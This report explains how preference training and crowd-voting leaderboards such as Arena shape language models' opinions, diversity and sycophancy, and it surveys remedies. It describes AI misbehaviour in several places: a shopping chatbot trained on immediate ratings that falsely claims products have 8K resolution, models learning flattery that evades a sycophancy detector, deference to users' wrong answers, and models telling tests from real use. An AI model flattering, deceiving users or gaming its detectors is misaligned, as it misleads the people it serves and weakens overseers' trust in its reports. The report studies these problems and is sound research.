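Answering this question requires comparing the same model before and after preference training. The 2023 scores may not be such a comparison, because OpenAI had published too little about its models to show that human feedback was the only difference between them. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the company's untuned ones. Pretrained models are also hard to survey. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites research in which surveys could not measure their bias because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. Santurkar and colleagues, however, repeated their analysis with different prompts and answer orders, and their results held.

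*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment training as a whole created disparities between English dialects and between the opinions of different countries, but also improved models' abilities in several languages. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models and tested them during training to find out which stage changes a model's opinions. They asked 550 open-ended questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

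Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat conversations, where the answers were mostly neutral, made its answers on immigration 38 percentage points more neutral. Most of this shift happened in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions with mostly supportive answers, instead raised support by 15 points. The developers of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

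Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and report minimal further change, but their detailed results show some large shifts. On abortion, immigration and climate change, the share of neutral answers fell by 5 to 24 points, depending on the topic and the training method. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO and 27 points under SimPO, a relative of DPO, but by only 1 point under DPO. Preference training seemed to make the models more opinionated, but it did not push them consistently in one direction.

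The researchers suggest that ordinary preference data changes opinions so little because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same side. They differ mainly in length, tone and style. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite sides and rewarded support for immigration, DPO raised the model's support by 53 points. PPO hardly changed it, probably because of the KL penalty.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on everyday decisions between opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and always rewarded the same side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the rewarded side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics absent from the training data. DPO and RLHF shifted the models in the same direction.

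The training also made the models worse at giving the other side's answer on request. They often could no longer recognise which answer matched the value described. A little extra training on recognition raised Llama 3.1's success at following either side from near zero to over 90%, and the model largely kept its new default. Dierking and colleagues designed the experiment to isolate one cause and do not claim that it describes commercial models, which learn from many objectives at once.

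*EVALUESTEER* (2025) reports that reward models favour secular and self-expressive responses, the same lean that Zhang and colleagues found in chatbots. But developers build reward models from pretrained language models, so the lean could come from pretraining rather than from the judges, as the title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that how closely reward models' opinions matched people's depended mainly on which model was used and much less on the demographic group.

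Preference training can therefore create a lean when the data contain one, but the evidence does not show that it created the lean in today's products. It is at least as plausible that the lean came from pretraining text or fine-tuning examples.

### Does training narrow the range of answers?

The evidence that training reduces variety is stronger. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used the OLMo 3 family because its developers had published the model at every stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

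| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards kept 93% of the original diversity. The Think version lost the most on open questions about values, where diversity fell by 78%. The researchers attribute this to its fine-tuning examples, which came from only two other models.

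The majority preferences of human judges cannot explain most of this loss, because the largest fall came before any preference training and OLMo 3's preference data came largely from models, not people. Preference training can still remove variety that nobody objected to. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. Under strong optimisation, the model uses one nearly all the time.

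A loss of variety is not always harmful. A model judge rated stories from both trained versions of OLMo 3 above the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, although the trained models' stories were more alike. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, just 38% of the fall in diversity remained on short programming problems, compared with 83% on a test of following precise instructions. One study summarised in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) found that preference-tuned models wrote a greater variety of valid programs than pretrained ones, because more of their programs worked.

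Answers to the same prompt resemble one another partly because they address the same subject. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to a well-known paper that described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind". The earlier paper compared the similarity of answers to one prompt with that of answers to unrelated prompts, which are bound to differ more. Some similarity remains after a fairer comparison, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity.

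### Can people's choices reveal their differences?

People can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model offers four secular replies, the two groups may make the same choice, and the data will not show that they disagree.

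Developers usually generate the options by sampling the same model several times. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, only 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. A model that gave a traditional response 4% of the time would produce about the same 15%, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help.

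A simple change of prompt worked better. The researchers asked one model to write four responses together that represented diverse values, so that each response made similar ones less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the prompt did not name the values.

They then tested whether models could learn from the choices. A GPT-4o judge played a user with a fixed preference, such as one for traditional answers, and picked from different sets of options. Fine-tuning on ordinary samples left the models close to where they started, even when the options came from 21 different models. With the more varied options, the trained models beat the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The simulated user was more consistent than a real person would be, so models would probably learn less from real choices. Varied options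 also only make the disagreement between groups visible, and a pooled reward would still not serve both.

Two public datasets now record who preferred what. One, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who described their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave. Each then held up to six conversations, some about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale and continued the conversation with their favourite. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual and helpful, but they were widely divided on whether a model should reflect their own values.

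Zhang and colleagues collected the second dataset, Community Alignment, with their varied sampling method. Annotators in the same five countries as the survey made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, and explained 44% of their choices in their own words. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, compared with one person per prompt in PRISM, so researchers can see directly how opinion divides on the same options.

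### Whose majority?

A pooled reward can at most reflect the majority of the people who supplied the judgments. The table compares several groups of judges with the public sample in Zhang and colleagues' survey.

| Judges | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT raters | About 40 | Mostly young, white or Southeast Asian, with a degree; almost nobody over 65 |
| HH-RLHF crowdworkers | 115 | English only; not balanced by age, gender or ethnicity |
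| PRISM participants | 1,500 | 99% of comparisons in English; balanced samples in the UK and US only |
| Community Alignment annotators | 3,603 | Five countries; 2,215 of them in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity |
| Zhang and colleagues' survey | 15,000 | Nationally representative samples in five countries |

The raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT resemble the groups whose opinions its models matched best in 2023. Almost none came from the older groups whose opinions the models matched badly. Santurkar and colleagues caution against reading too much into this because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

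Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM data to simulate a small sample of people choosing one model for the whole population. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the population was slightly higher than when a representative sample of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Samples of only men gave worse results for the US population as a whole. Rankings also changed by region, with one model rising seven places among participants in Africa. Kirk and colleagues warn that samples of 100 people are noisy.

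The most popular model also fell short of a majority. In the US sample, participants who saw it alongside three others chose it 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

Much less is public about the users whose reactions companies train on. Kirk and colleagues describe WildChat and Chatbot Arena as drawing on narrow communities, and neither dataset records demographics as PRISM does. Paid participants are a poor substitute for these users, since only 7% of those in PRISM said in late 2023 that they used language models every day. Even a full description of a product's users would not show whose reactions make up most of the training data, because some users react far more often than others.

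## What do public voting sites show about judging models by crowd preference?

Companies publish little about how their users' choices affect their models. Arena, a public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is easier to study because it has released some of its votes and outside researchers have audited it. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and took its current name in 2026. That year, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million total votes (Arena, 2026).

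The votes affect training as well as publicity. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models. The company earns its revenue by selling these evaluations, so some of its customers also compete on its leaderboard.

### From votes to a ranking

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, as developers do for a reward model, but gives each language model a single score instead of scoring each answer. Fitting the scores this way accounts for the opponents a model faced, which a plain win rate would not. Arena reports the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings. Ignoring ties, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

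Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this method assumes stable conditions, but Arena's visitors ask different questions over time. Non-English prompts rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. If Arena retires a model before such a change, the model's old results still affect its rivals' scores, even though it might have done much better or worse on the new prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final order of the others.

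### Length and formatting

Voters may choose an answer because it is longer or neater, not because it is more accurate. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction for this in August 2024, which they call style control. They added four features to the regression that produces the scores: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula becomes

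log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + γ × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The regression estimates γ, the effect of length, together with the models' scores. It can separate the two because the same model sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter one. The regression divides the difference in length by the total length, so a 20-word gap counts for much more between answers of 40 and 20 words than between answers of 520 and 500.

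Suppose γ is 1 and two models are equally good, but A writes 600 words and B writes 300. The length term is 0.33, so A wins 58% of the time. An ordinary ranking would put A nearly 60 points ahead, while style control would give them equal scores.

When Li and colleagues applied the correction to real votes, length had by far the largest effect of the four features. The small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and the largest Llama 3.1 model rose substantially. On a set of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first.

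Style control may also remove some real quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better, and the regression may attribute all of the improvement to length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say that randomised trials would give a clearer answer. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a later version that adds emoji and emotional tone to the features.

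Experiments with planted errors avoid part of this difficulty because the researchers know which answers are wrong. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and language models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Surge AI reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, compared with 27% disagreement among InstructGPT's raters. But Surge sells competing human ratings, so someone without that interest should repeat the check.

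### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and said that an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Testers soon noticed that the version on the site was not the one Meta had released.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', with frequent emoticons. Surge AI gives the example of someone who asked what time it was and received several bulleted options, bold text and emoji. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

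LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI denied a separate accusation that the company had trained its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

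Style control moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain a fairly small part of the gap between the two versions. Many accounts nevertheless treat the episode as proof that voters reward formatting. The rest of the gap could come from features that style control left out at the time, such as emoji and enthusiasm, or from better content.

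### Testing many versions in private

Singh and colleagues examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private models on the main site in the run-up to Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had tested ten on the main site. A company could see how each version scored, release the one it liked and leave the other scores unpublished. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

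Submitting several models and picking the highest scorer is best-of-N sampling with whole models instead of single answers, and the winner may owe its score partly to luck. Suppose a company submits 20 identical copies of a model, and chance typically moves each copy's score by about 10 points. The highest score will be about 19 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

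Arena replied, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way. The two sides also disagree about how much a company gains by testing many versions. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that this number depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

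Arena's estimate covers only the advantage a company gains by luck, which new votes remove. If voters really like some versions more than others, the advantage of picking the most popular one lasts. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is reasonable when voters' preferences track quality, but when they don't, testing 27 versions makes a company more likely to find one that appeals to voters' weaknesses. OpenAI reportedly took a similar risk when it chose the GPT-4o version called HH.

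### Unequal access to the votes

Companies also learn from the prompts and votes their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. One reason is that Arena shows leading and new models more often. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

Arena disputed the claim that open models had received only 8.8% of the data and gave a figure of 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from what each side counts as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose developers publish only the weights, such as Llama. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

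Access to this data is useful partly because visitors often submit prompts that have appeared before. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a small Llama model, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

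| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, which uses prompts like Arena's, but did not improve its general knowledge. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had chosen the test because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's own, but that figure may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that such data can improve a model's score on a closely related test, but not how many places the model would gain on the leaderboard with real voters.

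### What Arena changed

Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated in April 2026, allows a company to list a model shortly before public release only if the company confirms in writing that the listed and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Scores based on pre-release votes are preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues requested. They had found that the site had effectively stopped showing 205 models but officially listed only 47 as retired.

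The policy does not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish the score of every private version and to cap the number of versions a company can test. Arena still lets companies test several versions in private, shares the conversations with them, and shows leading models more often. The rules would now catch another case like Maverick, in which the tested and released models differed, but a company can still release whichever of its versions voters found most appealing.

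### Coordinated votes and dishonest feedback

People who want a particular model to win could vote dishonestly, and a small number of votes can change the rankings because many models have similar scores. A 17-point lead, enough to pass four models in the Cohere test, means winning about 52.4% of comparisons instead of 50%. For a model with 3,000 votes, that is a difference of about 70 votes. Raising its score by 100 points would take about 420 votes.

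Arena hides the models' names during a comparison, which makes it harder to favour a particular model. An early version of its policy, from LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, also mentions a procedure for identifying anomalous users. Publishing the ranking code and some of the votes lets outsiders look for irregularities. Collecting more votes also helps, since the same 70 votes matter much less among 30,000.

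Dishonest feedback can also change a trained model. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) analyse raters who misreport their preferences to get the model they want. They prove that, for one existing method of learning from diverse raters, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

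One remedy is a "strategyproof" method, under which each rater does best by being honest, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. Their proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a result about voting which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options.

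Suppose a method always picks the favorite answer of the first of five raters. She values answer X at 1 and answer Y at 0.99, while the other four value X at 0 and Y at 1. The method picks X, which has an average utility of 0.2, although Y averages almost 1. The first rater has no reason to lie, but the other four have no influence. A method that always chooses between the same two options does badly whenever everyone prefers a third.

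Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise based on medians. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater claims a weight of 30 instead, the mean rises to 6.4 and the median stays at 1, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. But if she really cares that much, the mean is the right choice for maximising average utility, and the median doesn't reflect the strength of her preference. A company that sees only the 30 cannot tell whether she is exaggerating.

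Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median for each feature and allows for uncertainty by assuming the less favourable estimates. With enough data, it is approximately strategyproof and comes close to the best average utility. It avoids the impossibility result by assuming that the model can vary each feature independently of the others. The method also needs a lot of feedback from each person. When the number of raters doubles, each must supply about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the guarantee the same. This might be practical for a small team of raters, but not for millions of users who each leave a few hearts.

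Kleine Buening and colleagues cite other defences that require less of each person, such as methods that tolerate a limited share of corrupted comparisons, whoever supplied them, and payment schemes that reward honest answers. They consider payments often impractical. A company would find it especially awkward to pay its own users for their reactions. None of this work measures how often people manipulate feedback.

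### How similar are voters and product users?

Like the users of a chat product, Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions without guidelines. Both groups are volunteers, so the most active people count for more. But many voters come to the site to test models, not to get something done. Singh and colleagues note that Arena's users skew towards developers and that a sample of 33,000 prompts contained dozens about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents. Somebody who votes for a confident but mistaken answer to a test question may never act on it, so they are less likely to discover the mistake than a customer with a real problem.

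Arena's results should apply best to side-by-side choices like those OpenAI collects, where users can also see that one answer is longer or better laid out. They apply less clearly to reactions to a single answer. Training on hearts barely changed the length of answers from Meta's assistant, but the thumbs classifier for its AI characters favoured long ones. A product team would need to measure the length bias in its own feedback before applying Arena's correction.

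*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. Its main evidence is the audit by Singh and colleagues, which documents selective reporting and unequal access but does not measure persuasiveness. The point about long tasks is stronger, because a voter comparing two answers can easily miss faults that appear only later. Arena has begun to cover some of these faults. According to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*, it has added an alignment ranking, which includes whether models take unauthorised actions or falsely claim to have finished a task.

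## How can training be corrected for flattery and short-term approval?

Most proposed remedies keep preference training and change one part of it: the examples a model learns from, the reward, when people judge an answer, who judges it, or how much weight users' approval gets. Researchers have tested most of these remedies only on narrow tasks. A remedy can also overcorrect and make a model disagree needlessly or ignore good evidence.

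### Examples that separate truth from opinion

An early remedy was to add training examples in which the user's opinion is unrelated to the right answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Google's PaLM models. Before this training, all but the smallest model nearly always rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but tended to accept them if the user claimed to believe them. The models had learned to follow instructions from examples, without RLHF, and that had already made them more likely to repeat a user's opinions.

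The researchers turned 17 public datasets into true and false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. An invented user agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the target answer depended only on whether the claim was true. The researchers first removed every claim that the model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. If a model can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones, it has no way to predict when the target answer will agree with the user, so it would learn to answer at random.

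Fine-tuning took 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. Afterwards, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer, and the larger ones rejected the false sums almost every time. The smallest model got worse and accepted every false sum, perhaps because it had only been guessing which claims were true.

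The improvement on opinion questions may have been narrower than these averages suggest. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) reports that the models improved on questions about language-processing research but not on those about politics or philosophy. The training prompts all featured a linguistics professor with a view on a claim about linguistics, so they closely resembled the one test on which the models improved.

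A company could also change who supplies the judgments. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people judge answers to their own questions. This is untested, but if it is right, sending the same conversations to independent raters would reduce the bias. The company would have to pay these raters, and they would know less about what the user needed. The change also would not help with misconceptions that the raters share.

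### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction to the reward that keeps the trained model from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the starting model did. Among the policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would produce. They prove that training reaches this policy if it subtracts a fixed amount, λ, from the reward of every answer that endorses the user's false belief.

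As before, m_agree and m_correct are the averages of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers and its corrections, and agreement increases whenever m_agree is larger. Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m_agree by e^(−β × λ), so agreement stays at its starting level when

e^(−β × λ) × m_agree = m_correct

Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m_agree / m_correct)

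If m_agree is no larger than m_correct, training would not increase agreement anyway and λ is zero.

Suppose every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correction. The ratio of the averages is then e^(0.5 × β), and λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β, so the penalty exactly cancels the advantage. Training at β = 2 would raise agreement from 30% to 54% without the penalty, but the penalty keeps it at 30%.

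When scores vary within each group, the penalty λ depends on β. Suppose half the agreeing answers score 1 and half score 0, while every correction scores 0.5. The two groups have the same average score, but strong training favours the high-scoring half of the agreeing answers. The formula gives a λ of 0.22 at β = 2 and 0.36 at β = 5. A developer who looked only at average scores would conclude that no penalty was needed.

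The penalty does not change how agreeing answers rank against one another, so training can still favour the clearer or better-written of them. It also leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place. In the example with a uniform gap, reducing agreement from 30% to 10% at β = 2 would take a λ of about 1.2.

Calculating λ for each prompt would require sampling and scoring many answers to it, which takes too much compute for a large training run. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still increase on some prompts if it falls on others.

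The method also needs a detector that can identify during training which answers endorse a false belief. Endorsement can be implicit, as when an answer leaves out the evidence against the user's view. Suppose the detector misses one in five agreeing answers, and the other numbers are the same as in the example with a uniform gap. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training.

| Optimisation pressure β | No penalty | Penalty with a perfect detector | Penalty with a detector that misses one in five |
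|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 30% | 37% |
| 5 | 84% | 30% | 58% |

At β = 5, three-quarters of the remaining agreeing answers are of a kind the detector misses. The model has mostly replaced open endorsement with endorsement that is harder to spot, and the detector's scores would show a large improvement.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tested a similar one, using a linear probe as the detector. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They trained the probe on activations from a reward model called UltraRM, using about 400 labelled examples. Opinion questions alone would have taught the probe to treat any agreement as sycophantic, even agreement that the earth is round. So they also included questions with known answers, and labelled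 agreement on these as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

They then asked a chatbot to comment on 300 poems, telling it in some prompts that the user liked the poem and in others that the user disliked it. They used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 comments per prompt. With UltraRM's ordinary reward, the comments depended more on the user's opinion as N increased. When they subtracted the probe's score from the reward, the comments depended less on the user's opinion.

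This shows that a penalty can work on one kind of flattery, but Papadatos and Freedman left its effect on the quality of the comments to future work. They also warn that probes can be brittle. Best-of-N only selects among answers the model already gives, whereas reinforcement learning could gradually train the model to write flattery that the probe does not detect.

### Judging after the consequences

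A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation does not yet know whether the television she chose will suit her, so her rating depends on her expectations, which the chatbot has just influenced. Training on such ratings can reward a chatbot for making customers too optimistic. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose asking for the rating after the customer has seen the outcome. Exposing real people to the results of bad advice would be costly and ethically difficult, so they use a language model to simulate the outcome, a method they call hindsight simulation.

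Even an imperfect simulation works as long as it ignores what the chatbot said, because the chatbot then gains nothing by exaggerating. The chatbot can persuade a customer that a television has 8K resolution, but this will not change the simulated television.

In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the features and prices of three products, and the simulated customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and chose the better of two conversations. True utility was −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature she needed and 0 if she bought nothing. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid.

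Training on immediate ratings steadily raised satisfaction but lowered utility below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on hindsight ratings increased both satisfaction and utility.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, half for each version of the chatbot. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

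| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same for both versions, so an A/B test based on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings at the end of a conversation would probably have missed the difference.

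The shopping task suits this method unusually well because the outcome depends on a few facts available to the simulation. Simulating what happens after someone ends a friendship would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with long chains of consequences will need more elaborate simulations. Hindsight can also miss some kinds of bad advice. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new, so their second rating could not show that the chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

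There is also little evidence that the method reduces flattery in general. Liang and colleagues gave their shopping models a standard sycophancy test, where lower scores are better. The original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700, and the version trained on hindsight ratings scored 0.667. They count the last result as an improvement, but it is much smaller than the improvement in shopping.

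Companies can sometimes use real outcomes. Cursor, for example, measures whether its agent's edits remain in a project. A chatbot company could ask users how earlier advice turned out, but it would have to wait for the answers, and many users would not reply.

### Written principles and AI judges

Developers can also replace many human judgments with written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and also provides the feedback for training a reward model. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Sonnet 5, the *System Card* (2026), says that post-training still aims at the values in a written constitution. The company also pays crowdworkers to compare answers, so its models' behaviour does not show the effect of the principles alone.

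Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that training a model on prohibitions is less likely to produce sycophancy than training it on preferences. A judge choosing the better of two answers must weigh accuracy, tone, detail and other qualities together, and can easily mistake agreement for quality. Checking an answer for factual errors only requires judging its accuracy.

The argument is plausible, but Cheng presents no new experiments. To support the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, the paper cites the 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, but in that study Claude 1.3 backed down far more often than GPT-4 when users doubted its answers. Cheng also concedes that prohibitions may not specify helpfulness or an appropriate tone, and flattery is partly a matter of tone.

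AI judges may share people's bias towards agreement. Papadatos and Freedman tested Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on AI judgments, and UltraRM, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. In best-of-N sampling on 100 poems, comments became less sycophantic as N increased with Starling-RM, but more sycophantic with UltraRM. This might be because AI judges favour agreement less than people do, but the researchers suggest that Starling-RM, the smaller model, may not have been capable enough to learn to favour sycophantic answers. A chatbot that Starling-RM's developers had trained against it was slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

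In the shopping experiment, the immediate ratings that taught the chatbot to make false claims came from a language model, not from people. An AI judge that knows only what the customer knows can be as easy to mislead as the customer. Shapira and colleagues' theory traces sycophancy to human preferences, so they say it supports feedback from rules and AI judges. But the same mathematics applies to any judge that favours agreement, and some of the grading criteria that Claude Opus wrote for Bhattacharjee and colleagues favoured agreement.

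### Limiting the weight of approval

A company can keep learning from users but give their approval less weight. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes reducing the weight of rewards for user satisfaction when they conflict with a correction the user needs. This is more selective than lowering the weight everywhere, but the company would have to detect the conflict, which is about as hard as detecting sycophantic agreement.

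A simpler correction is to cap how much approval can add to an answer's score. Even with a low weight, a large enough lead in approval can outweigh a loss of accuracy. If the company limits approval to a bonus of between 0 and 0.5 points, approval can decide between answers of similar accuracy but can never make up for a full point on the accuracy score. The drawback is that if the accuracy score is wrong by a full point, users can't correct it, however dissatisfied they are.

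Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to testing different weights. The version that put less weight on them lost less helpfulness but also gained fewer hearts. Companies can also set limits after training. Meta capped reward-model win rates, and OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

### How sycophantic are current models?

How much a model's flattery appears to have been reduced depends heavily on the test. Anthropic reports in its system card that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It bases this on about 2,900 sessions in which one AI model played out scenarios with Sonnet 5 and another scored its behaviour. Both were also Anthropic models, so they may share some of Sonnet 5's blind spots. The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". Anthropic cautions that the scores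 are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. Sonnet 5's internal activity also appears to distinguish tests from real use most of the time, although Anthropic has found that this has only modest effects on its behaviour.

The same model looks much worse in an independent test. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a user's suggested answer that differed from the model's own. Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so these rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones. The result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a model can stop praising bad business plans and still defer to users on exam questions.

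*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) measured how much models' performance on exercises fell when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion. One version of the test added a plausible but wrong justification written by another model. Every model did worse. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were highly vulnerable to the wrong justifications despite being among the strongest models without them. Reasoning skill was only weakly related to resistance to misleading suggestions.

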